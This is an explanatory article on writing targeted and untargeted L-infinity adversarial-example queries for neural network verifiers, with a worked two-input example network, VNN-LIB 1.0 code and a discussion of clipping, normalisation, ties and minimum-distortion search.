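# Encoding targeted and untargeted L-infinity adversarial examples as constraints for neural network verifiers

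## What a verifier is asked when it searches for an adversarial example

A neural network verifier is a program that determines mathematically whether any input in a given set makes a trained network produce an output that meets a given condition. Its best-known use is the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ very slightly from one it gets right. An ordinary test covers a single input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, and the neighbourhood of one photograph contains far more inputs than anyone could test. A verifier analyses the whole neighbourhood at once, so it can also prove that no adversarial example exists there.

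The question put to a verifier must be written as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. If the adversarial example has to produce one chosen wrong class, constraints joined by "and" are enough. If any wrong class will do, the constraints include an "or", which some verifiers don't accept and others handle only by splitting the problem into parts.

### Classifiers and small changes

Most classifiers in this field are ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each result. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces K raw scores y_1 ... y_K, called logits, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

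"Slightly different" needs a measure, and verification work usually takes the L-infinity distance, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as the maximum change to any coordinate. For a centre a and another input x,

‖x − a‖∞ = max over i of |x_i − a_i|.

Moving from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.85, 0.5) changes the coordinates by 0.05 and 0.1. The L-infinity distance is the largest of these changes, 0.1. All inputs within distance ε of the centre form the L-infinity ball, which is a square in two dimensions and a box in higher dimensions. With ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image with values from 0 to 1 can change at the same time, each by up to a tenth of the brightness range.

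The verifier does not check whether two inputs in the same ball look alike to a person. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, ask whether an image and a crop of it should count as similar; the L-infinity distance between them can be very large. The person who writes the query has to choose the ball and ε, and the verifier's answer holds only for that choice.

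Let c be the true class of the centre, which is the unperturbed input. An adversarial example is an input in the ball that the network assigns to a class other than c. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes untargeted from targeted examples. The network may assign an untargeted example to any class except c, but it must assign a targeted one to a particular wrong class k, the target class, chosen before the search. Every targeted example is therefore also an untargeted one, but a search with k = 2 will pass over an input that the network assigns to class 3. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) instead uses "target class" for c, the class that the classifier should keep.

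### Turning the property into a query

What the user hopes for is a statement about every input in the ball:

for every x, if ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε, then the network puts x in class c.

Verifiers do not take the question in this form. They search for a single input that meets a list of constraints, so the user has to supply the violation of the property. Getting there takes two steps of elementary logic. "Not every x has the property" becomes "there is an x without it". And the negation of "if x is in the ball, then its class is c" is "x is in the ball, and its class is not c". Together:

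there is an x such that ‖x − a‖∞ ≤ ε and the network does not put x in class c.

This is the definition of an untargeted adversarial example. For a targeted search, the second half becomes "and the network puts x in class k". Bounds on the input coordinates express the first half, and inequalities between logits express the second.

The "and" in the middle is easy to get wrong. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) print an implication arrow there when defining both kinds of adversarial example, so the condition reads "if x lies within ε of the centre, then its class is k". Read literally, this makes every image outside the ball an adversarial example, because an implication with a false premise is true. This is only a slip of notation, since the constraints they give the verifier require both conditions. But if someone copied the formula itself into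 a query, any permitted input outside the ball would satisfy it, whatever the network.

A query consists of the network and constraints on its inputs and outputs. Tools exchange queries in a text format called VNN-LIB, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) formally define the meaning of its second version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A query is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the inputs makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For an untargeted search, a satisfiable result means that an adversarial example exists, and an unsatisfiable result proves that the classifier is robust on that ball. For a targeted search, an unsatisfiable result proves only that class k never wins in the ball, and leaves open whether some other wrong class does.

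By settled convention, the specification defines a counterexample, so the property is proven when the verifier reports "unsatisfiable". Newcomers often find this backwards. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follows this convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Suppose a user forgets the negation and asks for an input in the ball that the network puts in class c. If the network classifies the centre correctly, the centre is such an input, so the verifier will correctly report "satisfiable", and the user learns nothing about robustness from this answer.

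The two answers also differ in the evidence that comes with them. With "satisfiable", the verifier returns an input, and anyone can run the network on it to check its class. "Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every input in the ball, so no single run of the network can confirm it. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that treats the network's layers as linear and piecewise-linear constraints alongside the user's, and decides whether all of them can hold together. It has an optional mode that produces a proof certificate for an unsatisfiable result, which a separate module checks step by step, but only some of Marabou's features work in that mode.

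### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier may also answer "unknown" when it cannot settle the query. The definitions of soundness and completeness in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allow for this answer. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true" ("unsatisfiable" in query terms), and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete.

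*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "complete" in a stronger sense that is more practical for queries. Given enough time, a verifier that is complete in this sense ends every query with either a valid adversarial example or a proof that none exists.

Incomplete verifiers can stop without an answer because they work with a relaxation. They compute a simply shaped set that contains every output the network can produce from the ball, along with some it cannot. If no point in this set gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one, no real output does either, and the verifier can safely return "unsatisfiable". If some point does, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce it. The relaxation can be very loose. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best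 L-infinity distance certified by incomplete verifiers was less than half the true distance to the nearest targeted adversarial example. A network robust at ε = 0.1 would then be certified only up to about 0.05. These results are for the incomplete methods of the time, on networks that had not been trained to be verified this way.

Complete verifiers can also end without an answer if they run out of time. In the same study, with a limit of 20 minutes per image, the verifier established errors on 14.36% of the test images and proved robustness for 69.19% on one network with 500 ReLUs, leaving about 16% undecided. On another network, with 4,804 ReLUs and a different training method, it settled every image, in 3.5 seconds on average, so size alone is evidently a bad predictor of difficulty. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified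 Training* (2026) still reports that complete verification of hard properties is often infeasible on a reasonable computing budget.

In the competition, a wrong answer scores much worse than no answer. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct result of either kind, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect result. A guess therefore improves a tool's expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

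### Why a failed attack proves nothing

People usually try a gradient attack before running a verifier, since the attack takes much less computation. It computes how the logits respond to small changes in the input, then moves the input in the direction that raises a wrong class's logit relative to the true class's. Projected gradient descent, the standard strong version, repeats this many times and pulls the input back into the L-infinity ball whenever a step leaves it.

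If the attack finds a point in the ball that the network misclassifies, that settles the question, just as a verifier's "satisfiable" does. If it finds none, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have gone in the wrong direction. As Brix and colleagues state, an unsuccessful attack therefore does not imply that the property holds.

Tjeng and colleagues ran projected gradient descent and a verifier on the same classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network tested at ε = 0.4, the attack found errors on 39.22% of the test images. The verifier found errors on 48.98% and proved the rest robust, so its figure is exact. The attack therefore missed an adversarial example in the ball for nearly one image in ten. At ε = 0.1, on a network of the same architecture, the gap was much smaller, 4.11% against 4.38%. The attack was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example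 lay close to the edge of the ball.

Attacks are still useful. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that attacks often expose non-robust cases quickly, and that proving no counterexample exists is harder. It is therefore sensible to run an attack first and use a verifier on the cases where the attack finds no counterexample.

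Papers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently for attacks, even when they describe the same behaviour. Guidotti and colleagues call a gradient attack sound but not complete because everything it reports is an adversarial example, but it can miss some. Szász and colleagues define the terms relative to robust cases instead. For them, a search that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing is complete but not sound, since it never rejects a robust case but can miss adversarial examples. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reserves "unsound" for algorithms that can only prove some of the false properties false, which also describes an attack.

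### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, two hidden units and three classes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.2)
- y1 = h1
- y2 = 2·h2 − 0.5
- y3 = 0.4 − h1

Take the centre (0.9, 0.4). The first hidden unit receives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is positive, so h1 = 0.5. The second receives 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1, so h2 = 0.1. The logits follow:

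- y1 = 0.5
- y2 = 2 · 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3
- y3 = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

The largest is y1. The network puts the centre in class 1, and class 1 is the true class, c = 1.

The margin of the true class over a wrong class k is y_c − y_k. Troxell and colleagues define a classifier as robust on the ball if and only if the smallest margin, over all wrong classes and all inputs in the ball, is positive. At the centre, the margin is 0.8 over class 2 and 0.6 over class 3, so class 3 is the runner-up there. This does not determine which wrong class, if either, can overtake class 1 elsewhere in the ball, because the margins change at different rates as the input moves. The second hidden unit receives only 0.1 at the centre, and lowering both inputs by 0.1 brings this down to −0.1, where the ReLU outputs zero. So even in the smaller of the two balls below, y2 follows one formula in part of the ball and another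 in the rest.

There are two questions to put to a verifier about this network:

1. Targeted: is there an input within ε of (0.9, 0.4) that the network puts in class k, for a chosen k of 2 or 3?
2. Untargeted: is there an input within ε of (0.9, 0.4) that the network puts in any class other than 1?

Each question arises at ε = 0.1 and again at ε = 0.2. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so for the same question, a "satisfiable" result at 0.1 would also hold at 0.2, and an "unsatisfiable" result at 0.2 would also hold at 0.1. A proof of unsatisfiability at 0.1 does not settle the question at 0.2.

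## Writing the perturbation ball as bounds on the inputs

The first half of the query limits the L-infinity distance between x and the centre a (many papers write x̂ for the centre) to ε. The largest of the changes |x_i − a_i| is at most ε exactly when every one of them is, so the condition splits into a separate one for each input:

a_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ a_i + ε.

An "and" joins all these bounds. An image of 784 pixels gives 1,568 inequalities, and the pixels are the only variables. Guidotti and colleagues give Marabou the ball in this form. The ball is a hyper-rectangle, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) note in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that every hyper-rectangle is a closed convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and no dents. VNN-COMP also allows an "or" on the input side, which Ladner and colleagues mention as a way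 to cover several boxes in one specification, but a single ball never needs it.

### Other distances

The L1 distance adds up the changes to all coordinates. The changes share one budget, so how far one pixel may move depends on how far the others have moved, and bounds on single inputs can't express that. The usual remedy, which Tjeng and colleagues give in an appendix, is an auxiliary variable δ_i for each coordinate. For a fixed ε the constraints are

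δ_i ≥ x_i − a_i, δ_i ≥ a_i − x_i, and δ_1 + ... + δ_n ≤ ε.

These are still linear and still joined by "and", but 784 pixels bring 784 new variables.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, instead used ReLUs to encode absolute values, with the identity |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. For z = 3 this gives 6 − 3, and for z = −3 it gives 0 + 3. Their verifier, an early one called Reluplex, was built with only the L-infinity distance in mind, but it already accepted ReLUs, so its code needed no change. The encoding does add one ReLU per pixel, and the verifier may have to consider two cases for each one. The auxiliary variables describe the same ball without the extra ReLUs.

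The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, so its ball is the set of inputs whose squared changes add up to at most ε². The squares make this constraint nonlinear, so Tjeng and colleagues need a different kind of solver, one that handles quadratic expressions.

A verifier restricted to linear constraints can still give a one-sided answer about L1 and L2 robustness. The L1 and L2 balls of radius ε fit inside the L-infinity ball of radius ε, so a proof of robustness on the box covers them too. An adversarial example in the box may lie outside them, especially in high dimensions. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, a corner of the box is at L2 distance 2.8 and L1 distance 78.4 from the centre.

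### Clipping to the valid range

If a coordinate of the centre is close to 0 or 1, part of the ball lies outside the valid range. Tjeng and colleagues intersect the ball with the set of valid inputs, which for a box just means taking the tighter of two bounds on each side:

max(0, a_i − ε) ≤ x_i ≤ min(1, a_i + ε).

Most pixels in a handwritten-digit image are background with a value of exactly 0, and clipping removes half of the interval for each of them.

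In the example, the centre is (0.9, 0.4). At ε = 0.1 the box is x1 in [0.8, 1.0] and x2 in [0.3, 0.5], so there is nothing to clip. At ε = 0.2 the upper bound on x1 would be 1.1, and clipping brings it down to 1.0. The bounds are then x1 in [0.7, 1.0] and x2 in [0.2, 0.6]. In the first version of VNN-LIB, which numbers the inputs from zero, they look like this:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.7))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
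(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
```

If the user forgets to clip, the box contains (1.1, 0.6), which is not a valid input. At this point, h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.5, so y1 = 0.5 and y2 = 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The tie satisfies the non-strict constraint y2 ≥ y1, so the point counts as an adversarial example of class 2. On the clipped box, the same query is unsatisfiable because class 1 leads class 2 by at least 0.1. The margin is smallest at (1.0, 0.6), where y1 = 0.4 and y2 = 0.3.

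Leaving out the clip to the pixel range can only enlarge the box, so an "unsatisfiable" result remains valid, but a "satisfiable" one may come from an input that can't occur. The constraints that Guidotti and colleagues give for Marabou contain only the ±ε bounds, so anyone who copies them should add the pixel range, or at least check that the returned image lies within it.

Tight input bounds also make the query easier to solve, since the verifier uses them to work out which ReLUs can switch between zero and non-zero output. On the clipped box, x1 − x2 lies between 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. It is always positive, so the first ReLU passes its input through unchanged and the verifier can drop it. The input to the second ReLU, x1 + x2 − 1.2, ranges from −0.3 to 0.4, so the verifier has to keep that ReLU. Because each input in a box varies independently, this interval arithmetic gives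 the exact ranges for the first layer, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

To measure how much the box matters, they also computed the ranges over all valid images for a digit classifier at ε = 0.1 and imposed the ball only afterwards. The mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, not counting about an hour of preparation shared by all images.

### Normalised inputs

Many image classifiers work on normalised pixels. For each colour channel, the preprocessing subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, so the network receives z = (x − μ)/σ. Subtracting μ does not change the distance between the centre and the perturbed input, but dividing by σ changes a radius of ε in pixel values to ε/σ in normalised values. For example, with σ = 0.247 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a common choice for colour images, the bounds on z are the normalised centre plus or minus 0.127.

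Each channel usually has its own σ, so the half-width of the box differs between channels. This box can be encoded with separate bounds on each input, but not in a tool that accepts only one ε for the whole image. Normalization also changes the valid range from [0, 1] to [−μ/σ, (1 − μ)/σ].

The bounds in the query depend on whether the model file starts with the normalisation step. If it does, the network's inputs are pixels and the bounds should be in pixel values. If the code that loads the images does the normalisation instead, the network's inputs are the normalised values z, and the user has to rescale the bounds.

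Both mistakes produce a well-formed query, so the verifier will not report an error. If a user forgets to divide by σ = 0.247, the box allows changes of only about 2/255, and a proof of robustness covers a quarter of the intended distance. Dividing when the file already normalises allows changes of about 32/255, which makes the box four times too wide, and the user may conclude that a robust classifier is vulnerable.

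It is safest to put the normalisation into the file, so that the query can use pixel values. This need not add a layer. If the first layer computes Wz + b, then

W(x − μ)/σ + b = (W/σ)x + (b − Wμ/σ),

which is a linear layer on the raw pixels with new weights and constants. Guidotti and colleagues do the same thing inside the network: they merge each batch normalisation layer, which rescales values using a mean and variance estimated during training, into the linear layer before it, because some verifiers don't accept such layers. Convolutions that pad the image border with zeros are an exception to the simple formula. A padded zero in normalised values corresponds to a pixel of value μ, so the merged layer would have to pad with μ instead.

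### Finding the smallest ε

Users often want the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists, which Tjeng and colleagues call the minimum adversarial distortion. Because the balls are nested, the query is unsatisfiable below this threshold and satisfiable above it.

The example network is small enough to find the threshold by hand. The margin over class 3 is h1 − (0.4 − h1) = 2·h1 − 0.4, which reaches zero at h1 = 0.2. At the centre, x1 − x2 is 0.5. Lowering x1 and raising x2 by ε each shrinks this difference the most, to 0.5 − 2ε, which equals 0.2 when ε = 0.15, at the input (0.75, 0.55).

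For class 2, the margin where both ReLUs are active is

(x1 − x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1.2) + 0.5 = 2.9 − x1 − 3·x2,

so the fastest way is to raise both inputs. But x1 hits its limit of 1.0 at ε = 0.1, and from there only x2 can move. The margin is then 0.7 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.233. (Without clipping, the answer would have been 0.2.) An untargeted search accepts either class, so its threshold is the smaller of the two, 0.15. These thresholds count a tie as an adversarial example.

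For a real network, the standard method is binary search. The user keeps a lower end, where the verifier has proved robustness, and an upper end, where an adversarial example is known, and queries the midpoint. For class 2, suppose an attack has found (1.0, 0.7), at distance 0.3. The first query, at 0.15, is unsatisfiable, and so is the next, at 0.225. At 0.2625 the verifier finds an example, so the threshold lies between 0.225 and 0.2625. Nine queries in total narrow the range to less than 0.001. A satisfiable answer can shorten the search, because the returned input may be closer to the centre than the queried ε, and its actual distance then becomes the new upper end.

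Timeouts cluster around the threshold, which makes it hard to locate exactly. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search that first tried 20 values of ε up to 0.4, then approached the threshold from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query timed out. Even with a one-hour limit, many queries timed out in the region where the answer changes. The search then ends with a gap between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest ε with a known adversarial example, and the result should include both numbers.

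People who build test problems exploit the same difficulty. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact threshold for small networks and set ε at fractions of it from 0.5 to 0.9999. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) finds hard cases by doubling ε and then bisecting.

The queries in a binary search for the threshold ε differ only in the size of the box, yet most verifiers start each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, let Marabou reuse conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has found to be impossible. A combination that is impossible on a large box is also impossible on every smaller box around the same centre, so the verifier can skip it there. A conflict found at a smaller ε may not hold at a larger one, so Marabou can't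 reuse it there. The speed-up was at most 1.9 times across three tasks, one of which was this search.

The alternative is to make ε a variable. The bounds become ε ≥ x_i − a_i and ε ≥ a_i − x_i, and the solver minimises ε subject to these and the output condition. This takes one extra variable and one run, but the solver must support optimisation as well as satisfiability checks. MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, works this way. An upper limit on ε, for example from an attack, still helps because without one the box is the entire valid input range, and the solver loses the tight bounds that make the problem easier to solve.

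### An early measurement of the smallest ε

Carlini and colleagues used binary search to find out how close attacks come to the true minimum distance, and whether a defence really pushes adversarial examples further away. They trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and a second version with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. For each of ten images they tried all nine wrong classes as targets, for 90 searches per network and distance metric. Each search started from an example found by a gradient attack and stopped when Reluplex had narrowed the range to 0.001.

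Many searches did not finish. For the L-infinity distance, 38 of 90 finished on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. For L1, the numbers were 6 and 64. Carlini and colleagues attribute the slower L1 searches to the 784 extra ReLUs and to larger starting distances, which required more rounds of binary search. They had no explanation for why the adversarially trained network was so much easier.

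On the ordinary network, the L-infinity searches that finished reduced the average distance from the attack's 0.042 to 0.038. The attack therefore usually came close to the minimum, though in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's.

The evaluation of the defence covers the 35 searches that finished on both networks. The average smallest ε rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this an improvement "by an average of 423%", which would literally mean a factor of 5.2.) In 7 of the 35 cases, the defence moved the nearest adversarial example closer.

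The factor of 4.2 is based on minima that are exact to within 0.001, so no stronger attack can overturn it for those 35 cases. It is less clear how far it extends to the other 55. On the ordinary network, the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042 in the finished searches but 0.063 over all 90, so the searches that finished were disproportionately those with a close adversarial example.

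The size of the network is the most dated part of the study. Later in 2017, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their verifier found the smallest distances to targeted adversarial examples two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, based on Reluplex times published by another group. They also ran their verifier on a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

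## Writing the output condition for a targeted and an untargeted search

The output condition has to express "the network puts x in class k", or "in any class except c", as linear inequalities between logits. For a single target class, there are two ways to do this, with slightly different meanings.

### One chosen wrong class

The literal translation requires class k to have the largest logit:

y_k ≥ y_j for every j ≠ k.

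This top-class condition consists of K − 1 inequalities joined by "and", so a digit classifier needs nine. Guidotti and colleagues give it to Marabou in this form. The alternative compares k with the true class only:

y_k ≥ y_c.

This pairwise condition is a single inequality. It holds exactly when the margin y_c − y_k is zero or negative.

Suppose the logits are (1.0, 1.2, 1.5), the true class is 1 and the target is 2. The pairwise condition holds, since 1.2 ≥ 1.0. The top-class condition fails because y_3 is larger than y_2, so the network puts this input in class 3. The same happens in the example network at the input (0.75, 0.75), where the logits are (0, 0.1, 0.4).

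The top-class condition always implies the pairwise one, because c is one of the classes j. An "unsatisfiable" result is therefore stronger for the pairwise condition, where it proves that k's score stays below c's throughout the ball. For the top-class condition, it proves only that k never has the highest score, and k may still overtake c where a third class scores higher than both. A "satisfiable" result is stronger for the top-class condition. An input that meets the pairwise condition is an adversarial example (leaving ties aside), but the network may assign it to a class other than k, so a user who needs class k should use the top-class condition.

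The two conditions also require different kinds of proof. Boetius and colleagues describe a property by a satisfaction function, a function of the network's outputs that is at least zero exactly when the property holds. For the pairwise condition, this function can be the margin y_c − y_k, which is linear in the logits. To rule out the top-class condition, the verifier has to show that some other class is ahead of k at every input, and that class may vary across the ball. The corresponding function, the largest of the differences y_j − y_k over all j ≠ k, is not linear.

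In the example, the two conditions give the same answers at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Class 3 at ε = 0.2 is the only reachable target. The ball of radius 0.2 contains (0.7, 0.6), where the logits are (0.1, −0.3, 0.3) and both conditions hold.

### Any wrong class

The classifier gives the right answer when y_c exceeds every other logit:

y_c > y_k for every k ≠ c.

Brix and colleagues state the robustness property in this strict form. The query needs its negation. If "every" fails, at least one of the inequalities fails, and the opposite of y_c > y_k is y_k ≥ y_c. The untargeted condition is therefore

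y_k ≥ y_c for at least one k ≠ c.

For three classes with c = 1, this is "y_2 ≥ y_1 or y_3 ≥ y_1". Like the top-class condition, it has K − 1 inequalities, but it joins them with "or". Guidotti and colleagues arrived at the same disjunction and left untargeted searches out of their Marabou experiments because Marabou then had no easy way to encode it.

The restriction k ≠ c is essential. If a script writes one inequality for every class, including the true one, the query will contain y_c ≥ y_c, and every input in the ball will satisfy the query.

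The negation led to pairwise conditions. Someone who starts from "the network puts x in some wrong class" would instead join K − 1 top-class conditions with "or". Although the two conditions can disagree about a single target, these two disjunctions accept exactly the same logits. The proof has two directions:

- If the top-class condition holds for some wrong class k, the pairwise condition holds for the same k, because c is among the classes that k matches or beats.
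- If y_k ≥ y_c for some wrong class k, let m be the wrong class with the largest logit (any of them, if several share it). Then y_m ≥ y_k ≥ y_c, and y_m ≥ y_j for every other wrong class j. So the top-class condition holds for m.

The class m may differ from the class k that the proof started from. With the logits (1.0, 1.2, 1.5), the pairwise condition holds for classes 2 and 3 and the top-class condition holds only for class 3, so at least one wrong class satisfies each condition.

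An untargeted query can therefore use the short version. For ten classes, the short version has 9 inequalities, while the long version has 81, in nine groups of nine. For 1,000 classes, they have 999 and 998,001 inequalities, respectively.

The equivalence requires non-strict inequalities. With ">" throughout, the logits (1.0, 1.5, 1.5) satisfy the pairwise condition for both wrong classes but the top-class condition for neither, because the two wrong classes are tied.

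Some properties have no true class to compare against, and these need the long version. Brix and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When another aircraft approaches head-on, neither "strong left" nor "strong right" should get the lowest score. A counterexample is an input where "strong left" scores below all the remaining options, or "strong right" does, so the query is an "or" of two "and"s.

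### Ties

All these conditions use ≥, so a tie counts as a violation. At the threshold ε = 0.15, the query for class 3 is satisfiable only because of the tie at (0.75, 0.55), where y1 = y3 = 0.2 and y2 = −0.3. Requiring y3 > y1 instead would make the query unsatisfiable.

For a proof, counting ties as violations is the cautious choice. An "unsatisfiable" result then means that c is strictly ahead everywhere in the ball, however the classifier's code resolves ties. This choice also suits the linear programming solvers that many verifiers rely on, which accept only non-strict inequalities. The drawback is that a "satisfiable" result may rest on a tie that the classifier resolves correctly. For example, NumPy's argmax function returns the first of several equal maxima, so in an exact tie between classes 1 and 3 it returns class 1, the true class.

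Rounding often breaks the tie before such a rule applies. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.75 − 0.55 comes out slightly below 0.2, and subtracting the result from 0.4 gives slightly more than 0.2. A computer running the example network will therefore put (0.75, 0.55) in class 3, by a lead of about 10⁻¹⁶.

To exclude ties, a user can require a small lead, such as y_k ≥ y_c + 0.001. An "unsatisfiable" result then no longer rules out adversarial examples with a smaller lead.

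Papers differ in how they treat the boundary. In the framework of Boetius and colleagues, a property holds when its satisfaction function is zero, so a tie would count as correct if that function were the smallest margin. Guidotti and colleagues define the ball by a distance strictly below ε but give Marabou non-strict bounds. The input (0.75, 0.55) is exactly 0.15 from the centre, so at ε = 0.15 it is outside the ball they define but satisfies the bounds they encode. In the example, these choices affect the answer only when ε is exactly at the threshold.

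### Logits instead of probabilities

Classifiers usually report probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits:

p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + ... + e^(y_K)).

All K softmax probabilities have the same positive denominator, and the exponential function is increasing, so p_k ≥ p_c exactly when y_k ≥ y_c. For example, the logits (1.0, 1.2, 1.5) become 0.258, 0.316 and 0.426, in the same order. The query can therefore compare logits. If the model file ends with a softmax layer, the user can remove it so that the verifier doesn't have to handle exponentials.

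This works only when the query compares classes with each other. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) also considers queries about the size of a probability. It proposes a relaxed form of robustness that ignores misclassifications in which the network's confidence is below a chosen threshold. In one example, a network recognises a horse with 85.64% confidence, and a perturbation of 16/255 changes the answer to "deer" with only 24.13% confidence. This is an adversarial example under an ordinary robustness query. With a threshold of 80%, verification succeeds because all the counterexamples for that image have low confidence.

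A confidence of 80% is not a linear condition on the logits, so Afzal and colleagues replace it with a linear condition on d, the winning class's logit lead over the runner-up. The softmax denominator contains at least the terms of these two classes, so the winner's probability is at most 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which reaches 80% at d = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Any answer with a smaller lead has a confidence below 80%, so the search can exclude it.

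With this replacement, the verifier may return a counterexample whose confidence is well below the threshold, but an "unsatisfiable" result is reliable. With ten classes, for example, a lead of 1.386 guarantees a confidence of just 31%, because the other eight classes may score as high as the runner-up.

The search condition for class k is now y_k ≥ y_j + 1.386 for every j ≠ k, and the short version of the untargeted query no longer works. With the logits (1.0, 3.0, 3.0), both wrong classes score 2 higher than class 1, but neither scores higher than the other, so the network isn't confident in either. The query therefore needs an "or" of K − 1 "and"s, one for each wrong class. VNN-LIB allows such combinations, but Afzal and colleagues note that most verifiers are optimised for simpler output conditions, typically only an "or" or only an "and".

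### The queries in VNN-LIB 1.0

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the format. The network is stored in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models. The constraints are in a separate text file that uses the syntax of SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers. The operator comes before its operands, so `(>= Y_2 Y_0)` means Y_2 ≥ Y_0. Numbering starts at zero, so the outputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 are Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2.

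This is the targeted query for class 3 at ε = 0.2, with the top-class condition:

```
; inputs and logits
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; the ball, clipped to the valid range
(assert (>= X_0 0.7))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; class 3 has the largest logit
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
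(assert (>= Y_2 Y_1))
```

All assertions must hold together, so no explicit "and" is needed. Deleting the last line leaves the pairwise condition. A correct verifier will report "satisfiable" with or without that line, and (0.7, 0.6) is one input it could return.

The untargeted query has the same declarations and bounds but a different output condition:

```
; inputs and logits
(declare-const X_0 Real)
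(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

; the ball, clipped to the valid range
(assert (>= X_0 0.7))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))

; class 2 or class 3 at least matches class 1
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0)
            (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Both inequalities have to be inside one assertion, because a verifier joins separate assertions with "and". Class 3 makes this query satisfiable too. For ε = 0.1, the bounds change to 0.8, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, and both queries become unsatisfiable.

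In this format, the implication arrow from the definitions of Guidotti and colleagues would move the bounds into an "or" and reverse their directions, because "if x is in the ball, then its class is 3" means "x is outside the ball, or its class is 3":

```
(assert (or (< X_0 0.7) (> X_0 1.0) (< X_1 0.2) (> X_1 0.6)
            (and (>= Y_2 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_1))))
```

The input (0.5, 0.0) satisfies this assertion because 0.5 < 0.7. But its logits are (0.5, −0.5, −0.1), so the network puts it in class 1. The input is also outside the ball.

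### Why version 1.0 split into dialects

Roy and colleagues write that because version 1.0 lacks a formal syntax, verifier developers implemented incompatible dialects of it. Demarchi and colleagues explain the format in prose, with a worked example but no grammar, and several of their explanations are ambiguous.

One inconsistency concerns the names of the inputs. For an image, version 1.0 permits either one index per dimension, as in X_1-0, or a single running number. Demarchi and colleagues specify row-major order for the running number, which means numbering along each row before moving to the next, but in their formula the numbers run down each column. In a 28 × 28 image, the first pixel of the second row is X_28 according to the text and X_1 according to the formula. If the query's writer follows one and the verifier's developer follows the other, the verifier will search around a transposed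 image.

A more serious ambiguity concerns the output constraints. Demarchi and colleagues describe them as the safe zone that the outputs must not leave, while the competition's files use them to describe the counterexample. The same file can therefore have two opposite meanings. Demarchi and colleagues also say that a disjunction can define several safe zones, and that verification should then succeed only if all the output conditions hold, but that requirement describes a conjunction.

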